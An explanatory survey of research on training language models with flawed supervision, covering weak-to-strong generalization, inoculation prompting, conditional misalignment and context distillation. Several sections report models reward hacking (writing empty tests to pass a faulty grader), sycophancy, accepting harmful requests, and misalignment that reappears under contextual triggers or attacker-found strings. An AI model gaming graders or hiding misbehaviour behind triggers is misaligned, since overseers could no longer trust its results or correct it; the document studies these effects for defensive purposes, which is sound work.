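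A student can surpass its supervisor because it already knows much of the task from pretraining, so the weak labels mostly show it which of its abilities to use. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on hundreds of pretraining checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo models. Students began to surpass their supervisors only after a certain amount of pretraining, and the shift was fairly sudden. In the researchers' mathematical model, training on weak labels improves the student only up to a limit set by the supervisor's bias.

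Longer training can undo some of the improvement. Burns and colleagues found that large students often improved at first and then got worse within a single pass through the data, as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point required correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a similar pattern in simple neural networks with plenty of data, where early training corrects label errors and overtraining can make performance worse again.

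The type of error matters as well as the number. In a simplified experiment, Burns and colleagues compared two sets of labels with the same accuracy. When the errors were random, the student model did much better than its labels. When the errors came from a supervisor that the student could imitate exactly, it improved little on them. They also made the weak supervisor trivial to copy by adding its verdict to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average performance gap recovered (PGR) then fell to 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks. Developers should therefore keep the weak supervisor's verdict out of the text the model reads during training.

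Copying supervisors' mistakes could become a bigger problem with more capable models. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of these mistakes. But their supervisors were small models, which the students had not learned to imitate during pretraining. Language models do learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may find human mistakes easy to predict. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic.

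### Prompting with weak labels

Burns and colleagues also put weak labels in prompts, five examples per prompt, for seven of the language tasks. Prompting did worse than fine-tuning on weak labels with small students, but about as well or better with the largest ones. Fine-tuning with an added confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer when that answer differs from the label, generally did better than prompting. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

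This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and the prompted students received only five labelled examples, far fewer than the fine-tuned students. At most, it suggests that prompting needed a capable student, as in the tests of invented facts, and that the choice of fine-tuning method can matter more than the decision to fine-tune.

The researchers also suggest that such tests may overstate how well prompting works. The models had probably seen similar tasks in pretraining, such as simple science questions, and prompting may work especially well when the right answer resembles familiar text. The researchers suspect that this familiarity helps prompting more than fine-tuning, though they had not tested it. If they are right, the results would apply better to a widely known rule about home addresses than to a judgement that people rarely write about.

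However, a model doesn't need to be familiar with the labels to learn from a weak supervisor through training. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise newer models that had learned from images without any labels. They kept these models' weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on their internal states. The best model reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so it recovered about 42% of the gap (PGR). These models can't be prompted, so the test doesn't compare training with oversight given in context.

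### Repairing the labels in context

A developer can also use a prompt to improve weak labels and then train on the result. Somerstep and colleagues wanted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini to learn to talk like a pirate from weaker models that had the right style but often got facts wrong. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B answered in pirate language that it was John Wayne. GPT-3.5 was given the same question, with other Falcon answers as examples in its prompt, and correctly answered in pirate language that it was Paul Newman. The researchers collected such answers and fine-tuned the strong model on them, without any instruction about pirates.

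Here the style is the intended lesson, and the false facts are the supervisor's errors. GPT-4o scored both from 1 to 10. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on a truthfulness test, with Llama 2 7B as the weak supervisor.

| Training method | Accuracy of content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rewritten in context | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Weak answers passed on through GPT-3.5 | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Weak answers mixed with the strong model's own | 7.92 | 2.38 |

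In the second method, GPT-3.5 trained on the weak answers and then taught GPT-4o-mini, which learned the style but also many of the errors. The third method replaced the confidence loss, which the researchers couldn't apply to OpenAI's models. It kept the answers accurate but mostly failed to teach the style. Rewriting the answers in context worked best overall, though some of the style could still be lost. With Falcon as the teacher, the style score was only 5.70.

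The method also helped with mathematics problems. Training GPT-3.5 on the weak teachers' answers often made it worse, but training it on the rewritten answers improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from the rewritten answers, so the benefit may shrink when a model is already good at the task.

The researchers' mathematical model, which treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, suggests why the rewriting helps. It assumes that the strong model can already behave in several ways, such as like an ordinary assistant or like a pirate, so the examples need to be good enough only to identify the right one. After that, the strong model writes the answer from its own knowledge, without the teacher's false facts. By contrast, if a student trains on the weak answers while a penalty of strength η keeps it near its starting point, its average error is at least

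(1 / (1 + η))² × B_weak + (η / (1 + η))² × B_start

Here B_weak is the squared bias of the weak answers and B_start is the squared bias of the untrained strong model. The full bound also has a third, nonnegative term. With no penalty, the student keeps all of the teacher's bias, and with a very large penalty it keeps all of its own. At η = 1 it keeps at least a quarter of each. No choice of η removes both biases unless one was already zero.

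With rewriting, the risk of choosing the wrong behaviour falls exponentially with the number of examples. If the teacher is biased, the rate depends on the square of the teacher's overlap with the intended behaviour, so halving the overlap quadruples the number of examples needed. But the proof assumes that the strong model already has the intended behaviour among its options, and that the teacher's mistakes don't resemble any of the other options. The second assumption could easily fail in the shop. If the clerk marks every reply containing a street address "not allowed", even when the address is the shop's own, the marks fit the wrong rule, and a strong model would infer that rule from the prompt and apply it even more consistently than the clerk.

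*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses three approaches in a mathematical framework and finds that each falls short of the desired weak-to-strong generalization. The alternative it proposes has better theoretical properties but is impractical to implement.

### Labels only for easy cases

Generalization from easy to hard cases seems to depend less on whether supervision is given in context or by fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues taught Llama 2 70B with easy questions and tested it on hard ones, measuring difficulty in several ways, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. They used prompts of eight or ten examples, adapters trained on 160 examples, or simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states. Prompting with easy examples recovered 70% to 100% of the gap between no supervision and supervision with hard examples.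 Adapters did similarly well on three of the four datasets, but seemed to do worse on school mathematics problems.

Larger jumps in difficulty reduced the benefit. On university science questions, eighth-grade science examples in the prompt recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Easy examples can still be the better choice if people label them more accurately. In one test, training on easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions with 20% wrong.

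Other studies found less transfer. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, based on models' performance, and trained several families of models. Performance dropped significantly as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, whether the test questions were harder or easier. Burns and colleagues found that training on easy chess puzzles improved average results but left performance on the hardest puzzles about the same or slightly worse. The encouraging results of Hase and colleagues may therefore depend on how researchers define difficulty and on what the model already knows.

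They also come from questions that have a correct answer regardless of what anyone wants. If a model infers from easy science questions that it should give true answers, the same aim applies to hard ones. The shop's clear cases fit more than one rule, as the sixteen marked replies did, so they don't settle what the assistant should do about hints. For example, a model that learned only to avoid writing out street addresses would still answer the question about the nearest tram stop. Making the model more capable wouldn't reveal which rule the developer meant.

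Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of this kind in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained. Some methods relied on prompts, including one in which the model labelled examples itself and was then prompted with them. Others used probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal states as input. One probe was trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger and then tested on harder material.

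The methods tended to find whatever feature was most prominent to the model, even when the prompt asked about a different one. When the researchers asked whether public statements were factually correct, most methods' answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. When the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Changing the punctuation or tense of a solution reduced accuracy less. This suggests that the shop's assistant could learn from easy cases to look for an angry customer or a formal tone, if these are more prominent to it than the risk to privacy.

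In a test closer to safety monitoring, the models had to tell harmful computer commands from safe ones. The probe trained on number comparisons ranked a random safe sequence above a random harmful one 87% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model. The methods were also overconfident. They gave political opinions, which have no agreed right answer, scores nearly as extreme as those they gave to solutions of mathematics problems. If a model is equally confident about everything, its scores can't be used to pick out unclear cases for someone else to review.

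These results weaken the case for relying on easy labels, but they don't favour either in-context oversight or fine-tuning. Canavan and colleagues didn't test supervised fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and their models had to answer without reasoning step by step.

### A prior that resists errors also resists corrections

A model can overcome wrong labels only if it has another source of information, usually its prior from pretraining. The same prior can make it ignore labels that are correct but unusual.

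Suppose the shop's owner runs the business from home and wants its address kept private too. The clerk correctly marks "Our shop is at 3 Station Road" as "not allowed". A model may treat this mark as a mistake if it initially gives the usual rule, that shops publish their addresses, 1,000 times the probability of the owner's rule. If it puts the chance of a wrong mark at one in twenty, each such mark multiplies the odds of the owner's rule by 19, as in the earlier example. After two marks, the usual rule is still ahead by 1,000 to 361, and the third puts the owner's rule ahead. If the model put the chance of a wrong mark at one in four, each mark would multiply the odds by only 3, and it would take seven marks to put the owner's rule ahead.

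In an ordinary shop, these marks would be mistakes, and the same calculation would give the number needed to mislead the model. A more sceptical model is harder to mislead in the ordinary shop, but it is also harder to teach the unusual shop's rule. It is impossible to tell from the marks alone which kind of shop it is.

The confidence loss involves the same trade-off. Write f for the student's probability that a reply is allowed, w for the weak label and s for the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

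L = (1 − α) CE(f, w) + α CE(f, s)

where CE (cross-entropy) grows as f moves away from its target. This is equivalent to training towards the single target (1 − α)w + αs. For their largest students, Burns and colleagues raised α to 0.75. If the label is "not allowed" (0) and the student's own answer is "allowed" (1), the target is 0.75, so the student learns to favour its own answer over the label. This is useful if the clerk made a mistake, but it also blocks the owner's correction.

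*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) makes the choice more explicit by training a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can answer. The method uses the strong model's own labels for those questions and improved versions of the weak labels for the rest. This makes sense when the questions have true answers. But a model may be very sure that a shop's address is public, and the method would then discard the clerk's mark where the developer needs it.

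When models learn from examples in a prompt, they differ in how much they follow the labels rather than their prior expectations. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares a model's answers without examples to its answers after examples with correct or systematically changed labels, such as "positive" and "negative" swapped. It concludes that small models can't learn the swapped meanings. In their review of earlier work, Ghosh and colleagues note that larger models are better at this. Larger models may also be easier to mislead. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, replacing every correct label with a wrong one lowered prompted GPT2-Large's performance by 8.5 points and prompted GPT-J's by 17.9.

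Fine-tuning gives developers more control over this balance, because they can repeat a correction until it overrides the model's expectations. But repetition also reinforces mistaken labels, which is why student models trained for longer learned more of their supervisors' errors. Stopping early limits this damage, but the model may lose corrections that take longer to learn. Developers can also train with a prompt that limits what the model learns from flawed examples, but they need to know what the flaw is.

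Reliable labels make the trade-off less severe. If two people check each mark about the shop's address and only one in a thousand is still wrong, a single mark multiplies the odds by 999 and almost cancels the model's bias toward the usual rule. This works only if the model treats these marks as more reliable than the others. In a prompt, the developer can say that the mark is deliberate and explain why, although Si and colleagues found that instructions didn't always overcome a strong bias. In fine-tuning, the developer can give the checked marks more weight or include more examples of the unusual rule.

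## Fine-tuning under a prompt and using the model without it

A developer can combine a prompt with fine-tuning, because the text a model reads during training also affects what its weights learn. Suppose the shop has 5,000 old chats in which the staff were friendly and knew the products well, but gave customers' addresses to anyone who asked. The developer wants the assistant to learn the friendliness and product knowledge but not the disclosures. Removing every chat with a disclosure might leave only a few hundred.

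### Asking for the flaw during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the flawed chats in the training set. The developer puts a prompt that requests the flaw, such as "You give customers' addresses to anyone who asks", in front of every chat and leaves the staff's replies unchanged. The developer then fine-tunes the model in the usual way and deploys it without the prompt. If the method works, the assistant is friendly and doesn't give out customers' addresses.

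Requesting a behaviour in the prompt can stop a model from learning it because the request changes the loss to −log p_θ(y | s, x), where s is the added prompt. For each token of the target text, training pushes up the model's score for that token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the original model gives the first token of an address a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. If the prompt raises that probability to 90%, the push is only 0.10, and the weights change much less. The prompt doesn't make a friendly greeting more likely, so the model still learns that from the chats.

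Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) independently published the method in the same month under the same title, *Inoculation Prompting*. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) treat it as one of four ways of "explaining away" a feature of the data, along with filtering the data, changing the reward, and adding a vector to the model's activations during training. They rewrote 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B to teach it traits such as overconfidence. All four methods substantially reduced the traits, though filtering individual tokens was less reliable for traits that spread over a whole answer.

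### A simple model of when it works

Wichers and colleagues write T(M, C) for how strongly a model M shows a trait T in a context C. Let M₀ be the original model, C₀ the ordinary context and C_s the context with the inoculation prompt s. M_s is the model after training under s, and T* is the level of the trait that the training data reward. They assume that training fully succeeds in its own context, so that T(M_s, C_s) = T*, and that a fraction k of the change carries over to the ordinary context. Then

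T(M_s, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀) = k [T* − T(M₀, C_s)]

Suppose the staff disclosed an address in 80% of the chats where someone asked for one, the original model does so in 5%, and k is 1.

| Disclosures the prompt produces before training | Change from training | Disclosures afterwards, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the prompt has no effect) | +75 points | 80% |
| 60% | +20 points | 25% |
| 80% | 0 | 5% |

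The method therefore blocks the flaw completely when the prompt alone makes the original model show the flaw at least as strongly as the data does (T(M₀, C_s) ≥ T*). The prompt also should not change the wanted trait. If asking for disclosures also made the original model friendlier, the model would learn less friendliness from the chats.

A low k is also a problem. Suppose friendliness is 30 out of 100 in the original model, with or without the prompt, and 70 in the chats. If k is 0.5, the deployed assistant reaches only 50, because half of what it learned depends on a prompt that is no longer there.

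In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 for most of the eight traits. Inoculating against brevity removed nearly all of the brevity but kept most of the playfulness the model learned from the same data. Inoculating against playfulness also blocked empathy, because asking the model for playful answers makes its answers more empathetic too.

### The first experiments

Wichers and colleagues also ran four larger tests, all with SFT, on data that taught something useful along with a flaw.

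| Model | Useful skill | Flaw in the data | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing Python | Code that passes only the visible test | Two of four prompts gave more correct solutions than before training, though every example cheated |
| Llama 3 8B | Rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings for any review that mentions ambiance | The best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
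| Gemma 2B | Finding common divisors | Telling users they are right | Most prompts that asserted the user was right made the model agree less with wrong answers |
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing persuasive replies | Insults | Four of five prompts reduced harassment more than a safety instruction added at test time |

As the formula predicts, prompts that brought out more of the flaw before training generally protected better against it. The correlation was 0.90 for the reviews, 0.69 for the insults, and 0.57 both for agreement with users and for cheating in another model, Mixtral. Small changes in wording could still have a large effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

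The formula predicts that the prompts shouldn't have helped with Qwen 2, because none of them made the original model cheat, but they did help. A small k for cheating could account for this, but the formula explains little if researchers have to adjust k for each trait. Instructions about unrelated matters, such as avoiding C#, worked much worse, so the meaning of the prompt mattered even in this model.

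Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When they put the prompt before only the Spanish examples, the model learned to answer in French.

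They also trained models under a single sentence, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to reduce emergent misalignment. It sharply reduced the broad misbehaviour that followed training on insecure code, on cheating and on odd tastes in art. For insecure code, a placebo prompt about writing code for users, which didn't mention the flaw, did not have this effect. But models trained under the "evil" prompt still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed. A shop that used this sentence might get an assistant that shows no general malice but still gives out addresses, so its prompt should describe the disclosures themselves.

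Removing a flaw doesn't necessarily teach the right behaviour either. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that, on a rebuilt version of the common-divisor test, inoculated models rarely went on to correct the user's mistake. This problem is separate from whether a flaw comes back, which *Conditional misalignment* and the work on personas below address.

### Describing the judge instead of the flaw

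Inoculation requires the developer to know the flaw and describe it, whereas evaluation-conditioned training requires a description of whoever judged the examples. The shop could label some marked replies "checked by a trainee in a hurry" and others "checked by an experienced clerk", train on both, and deploy the assistant with a label that no training example had, "checked by the owner, with unlimited time".

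Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on political writing. Every training answer had a progressive or conservative slant and a label saying which. At deployment, the label was "UNBIASED". The model treated opposing sides even-handedly in 64.8% of test pairs, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The original model scored 82.0% with the same instruction, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by training on slanted data. The original model also refused more often, in 8.7% of answers against 0.5%.

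A second experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to judge users' answers to simple sums. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. The label gave the evaluator's suggestibility, and at deployment it was set to 0%, lower than any value in training. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. Results varied widely, and three of the nine training runs showed little benefit.

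This second test is easier than it looks because part of the training already rewards honest behaviour. If the points for accepting a wrong answer average 1, a model without labels gains nothing by checking the sum. With labels, it can score higher by rejecting wrong answers whenever the evaluator is not very suggestible, and it only has to extend that pattern to 0%. The political data in the first experiment contain no even-handed answers, so that experiment is better evidence that a model can infer what a stronger judge would want.

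### Which training prompts confine a lesson

Developers often fine-tune under a fixed system prompt without intending any inoculation. Sometimes the model shows the new behaviour only under that prompt, and sometimes under other prompts too. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant, which influences its behaviour even under prompts that call for a different character. On this account, training under a prompt close to the default changes the default persona itself, so the new behaviour appears under many other prompts, while training under a more distant prompt has a local effect.

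They tested this with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, four behaviours and 15 system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins (after a case at OpenAI), reasoning briefly, agreeing with users who are wrong, and reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task. They tested each model under the other prompts as well as its own and calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

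leaving out prompts that asked for the behaviour. To place the prompts, they ran the original model on 10,000 web texts under each one, averaged its activations at the last token, and measured the cosine distance from the average under the default prompt. This distance, which they could measure before any fine-tuning, correlated with narrowness at 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. It is useful for ranking prompts, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained, and the researchers don't offer it as an estimate of how far a given behaviour will spread.

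They then changed the distance deliberately. Before teaching Qwen to reward-hack under a "playful mentor" prompt, they trained it to respond to web texts under that prompt as it would by default. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, so the hacking became as common under other prompts as under the training prompt. Ordinary training could have a similar effect. Teaching Qwen to mention goblins with no system prompt reduced the narrowness of later sycophancy training from 20.7 points to 7.4. A prompt that limits where a learned behavior appears after one round of training may therefore fail to do so after the next.

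### When the prompt and the training disagree

Zhao and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that directly test oversight in a prompt against behaviour from fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests. They then told this model and the original, in a prompt, either to refuse such requests (the safety prompt) or to accept them (the malicious prompt). The table shows how often each model accepted.

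| Model | No system prompt | Safety prompt | Malicious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Fine-tuned to accept | 100% | 26.2% | 100% |

The safety prompt, only a few sentences long, stopped about three quarters of the fine-tuned model's harmful answers, but the model still accepted a quarter of the requests. Under the malicious prompt, the original safety-trained model still refused about a quarter of requests. The test used one small model and one prompt of each kind, so the exact figures won't carry over to other models. For the shop, the results suggest that a rule in the system prompt would reduce but not end disclosures by an assistant that had learned to make them from old chats.

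An explicit ban was even less effective against a behaviour that the model had discovered through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, which accepted any solution whose own test function ran without an error. The model learned to write empty tests, and did so in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that prohibited it.

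Their remedy, persona-preserving regularization, adds a penalty for changing the model's behaviour under the default prompt. In SFT, the loss becomes

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + average over x of KL(p_θ₀(· | s₀, x) ‖ p_θ(· | s₀, x))

where θ₀ are the original weights, s₀ is the default prompt, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The model can learn the task under the training prompt as long as its answers under the default prompt stay much as they were. For reinforcement learning, the researchers reverse the order of the two distributions, which penalizes answers that the original model would rarely give. The ranges below cover the same four test prompts for each method.

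| Training | Answers that cheat | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.3–43.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.8–54.7% | 43.3–45.4% |
| With an inoculation prompt | 23.3–45.1% | 37.8–40.0% |
| With a standard penalty for departing from the original model | 0% | 38.9–42.0% |
| With persona-preserving regularization | 0–0.2% | 42.7–45.1% |

The regularizer nearly eliminated cheating and kept most of the gain in correct solutions, though that gain was small and individual runs varied by several points. The model also stopped cheating under the training prompt, so the regularizer seems to have kept it from learning to cheat, which is better than confining the cheating to that prompt. When SFT examples taught cheating directly, the regularizer confined it instead. Qwen then cheated 74.2% of the time under its training prompt and 10.7% under other prompts, compared with 69.0%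 and 69.5% without the regularizer. Llama still cheated 24.5% of the time under other prompts with the regularizer.

Inoculation did poorly in this test, but it has done better in other reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time under a prompt that hinted at it, but almost never did so when the hint was removed. The two experiments used different tasks and prompts, so it isn't clear why their results differ. The right prompt may also depend on the kind of training. Alex Mallen, a co-author of the Wichers study, notes that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while SFT needed prompts that named the specific trick.

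### Misbehaviour behind a contextual trigger

Ordinary test questions can't show whether a remedy has removed a behaviour or only tied it to certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* describes tests of three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation. In each case, the model did well on ordinary questions but worse when the prompt had something in common with the training data.

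| Training | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | Misaligned in under 0.4% of answers | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler, with inoculation | Gives its name as Hitler in at most 1% of answers, in seven of ten runs | Near 100% |

In the first two rows, the cue was an instruction to put the answer in a Python string. In the last, it was the inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Later harmless training worked best by far, though it took many examples and still left the rate above the original model's zero. Mixing was much less effective than it looked on the ordinary test. Even with 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o seemed almost fully aligned unless the prompt contained the cue.

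A developer who doesn't know what was wrong with the data would struggle to guess which cues bring out the bad behavior. One GPT-4o model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the opposite of the inoculation prompt, also brought back the Hitler persona in some runs. After training with a different inoculation prompt, only wording very similar to that prompt brought the persona back. After inoculation against insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

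The researchers suggest that a model can lower its training loss by changing its general tendencies or by learning tendencies that depend on the context. The three remedies weaken the general change but can leave the context-dependent one in place. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that this context-dependent learning accounts for part of inoculation's apparent success. They found that any fixed prompt during training, even an arbitrary one, can make a model show what it learned, including wanted traits, only when that prompt is present. Rewording the prompt from one example to the next restored the wanted trait in ordinary use, but also brought back more of the unwanted one.

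Dependence on the prompt explains only part of the effect, though. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment in three models with 6.9 billion weights from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%. They did better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained when the test included the inoculation prompt. If training had only made the misalignment depend on the prompt's absence or presence, restoring the prompt should have removed all the protection.

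The triggers also weaken when the training examples come from the model itself. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for them. When the prompt was restored, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including reasoning in the training answers also lowered the rate, to 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 18.4% in an earlier test without reasoning. The reasoning may supply a harmless motive for the wrong answers, such as that the user wants them as part of a game.

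These differences may explain why inoculation has worked better at Anthropic. Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where the model reasons before answering and learns from its own answers. When Anthropic instead added a permissive prompt to finished episodes and used them for SFT, misalignment remained, especially when the model acted as an agent.

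### Attempts to close off the trigger

The original method never shows the model the wanted behaviour without the inoculation prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) address this by setting aside clean examples, 5% of the data, and repeating them until they make up a quarter of the training run. The flawed examples keep the inoculation prompt, while the clean ones appear under many other prompts, including ordinary ones, statements such as "Honey can remain edible for very long periods", and instructions to reject the flaw.

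Across six combinations of model and trait, this method reduced the flaw under ordinary prompts and kept more of the wanted behaviour than plain inoculation. Putting flawed examples in the clean set made the flaw much more common in ordinary use, while treating clean examples as flawed did little harm. The shop should therefore put a chat in the clean set only if it is sure the chat contains no disclosure. But a user who asks for the flaw can still get it.

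Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, train a new token that users can't type to stand for the flaw, use it in place of the English prompt, and remove it before deployment. A Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice with the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user typed the inoculation prompt or a close variant. With the new token, the rate was 0.1%. The method failed against sycophancy and harassment, and in OLMo it lost part of the wanted behaviour. Attackers with access to the weights could find strings that brought back some of the bad advice in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

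Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with an adapter trained to produce the flaw and then frozen. They train a second adapter on the mixed data while the first is attached, and deploy the model with only the second. This also works for flaws that no prompt can bring out, such as writing in a cipher the model doesn't yet know. It left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. The simplest version lost more of the wanted behaviour, and versions that kept more of it left more triggers.

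Moving the inoculation into earlier training has had mixed results. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), training a model on unsafe examples before training it on risky advice cut misaligned answers on other subjects from 41% to 17%. This was about as effective as inoculation prompting on those subjects, but less effective on the subject of the advice itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not inoculate a model against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. Putting a sentence in front of each training example may therefore have an effect that training on documents does not.

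A training prompt can greatly reduce how often a flaw appears in ordinary use, but developers can't rely on it to confine the flaw to one context. Researchers test only the prompts they think of, and someone looking for a customer's address may try many more. Training on clean data remains safer. In experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, models trained only on clean examples showed less of the flaw across ordinary prompts than models trained with their improved inoculation, but needed twenty times as many distinct clean examples. Addresses are easy to find and replace, so the shop should remove them from the old chats before training and save inoculation for flaws that it can describe but can't edit out.

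## Training a model to behave as if the prompt were still there

Context distillation trains a model to keep behaving as a prompt asked after the prompt is removed, whereas inoculation removes the training prompt in the hope that the behaviour will go too. Suppose the shop's system prompt has grown to four pages, covering the address rule, the reasons for it and the exceptions for couriers and ambulance dispatchers. The assistant follows the prompt well, but it adds to the cost of every answer, takes up room in the context window and might leak to users. The developer would like an assistant that acts the same way without it.

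### Turning a prompt into a training target

Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt is a poor way to make it behave as if the prompt were still there, because this trains the model to produce similar text rather than to respond to it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt gives 64 a very high probability of coming next. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it does continue the count if someone resumes the sequence.

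Their alternative, context distillation, uses two copies of the model:

1. The teacher keeps the original weights θ₀ and has the prompt c in front of every text it reads.
2. The student starts from the same weights but never sees c.
3. Both copies read the same text, and each computes probabilities for the tokens that could come next.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

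The loss is

L(θ) = KL(p_θ₀(X | c) ‖ p_θ(X))

where Askell and colleagues drew the texts X from a large general corpus. Later versions usually start from requests and have the teacher write the answers.

In ordinary SFT, the developer must supply the right answers, such as the five hundred refusals. In context distillation, the prompted model supplies them by applying the rule to each case in context. If the teacher recognizes the question about the nearest tram stop as a request for an address, the student can learn to decline it without anyone having written that refusal. Adding in-context inferences to the training data, which helped Gemini with reversals and syllogisms, works in a similar way. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and it isn't trained directly on kinds of request that the developer left out.

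Askell and colleagues distilled a prompt containing fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many but not all of the researchers' tests. Both produced less toxic text than the original models, and the reductions were similar at the largest sizes. Contractors who chatted with the models chose the prompted version over the distilled one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence of a small loss from distillation. Distillation's advantage over simply fine-tuning on the fourteen conversations shrank considerably when they gave the trained models a short prompt, so a few lines of context could supply part of what distillation had added.

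Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, presented the technique as a general way of learning. They report that it can move abstract statements, concrete examples and step-by-step reasoning into the weights. For the shop, these would be the rule, the sample dialogues and the worked-out exceptions. They also expected the technique to become more useful as models got better at in-context learning, because the prompted model serves as the teacher and would make better use of its prompt.

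### Learning from the student's own answers

A student that trains only on the teacher's answers practices continuing good openings, but after deployment it has to continue its own. If it begins a reply with "She lives", its training hasn't covered what should come next. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and on-policy training avoids it by using the student's own answers.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, minimize

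L(θ) = E [ (1/|y|) Σₜ KL(p_θ(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_T(· | c, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)) ]

Here x is a request from the training set and y is the student's answer to it, written without the prompt. E stands for the average over requests and answers. The sum runs over the tokens of y, and dividing by their number, |y|, gives the average per token. At each token, p_θ is the student's distribution over possible next tokens, given the request and the answer so far. The teacher's distribution, p_T, is for the same position in the same answer, but with c in front. The KL term at one position is

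Σ_v p_θ(v) log [p_θ(v) / p_T(v)]

where v runs over the vocabulary, or in practice over the 256 tokens with the highest probability under the student.

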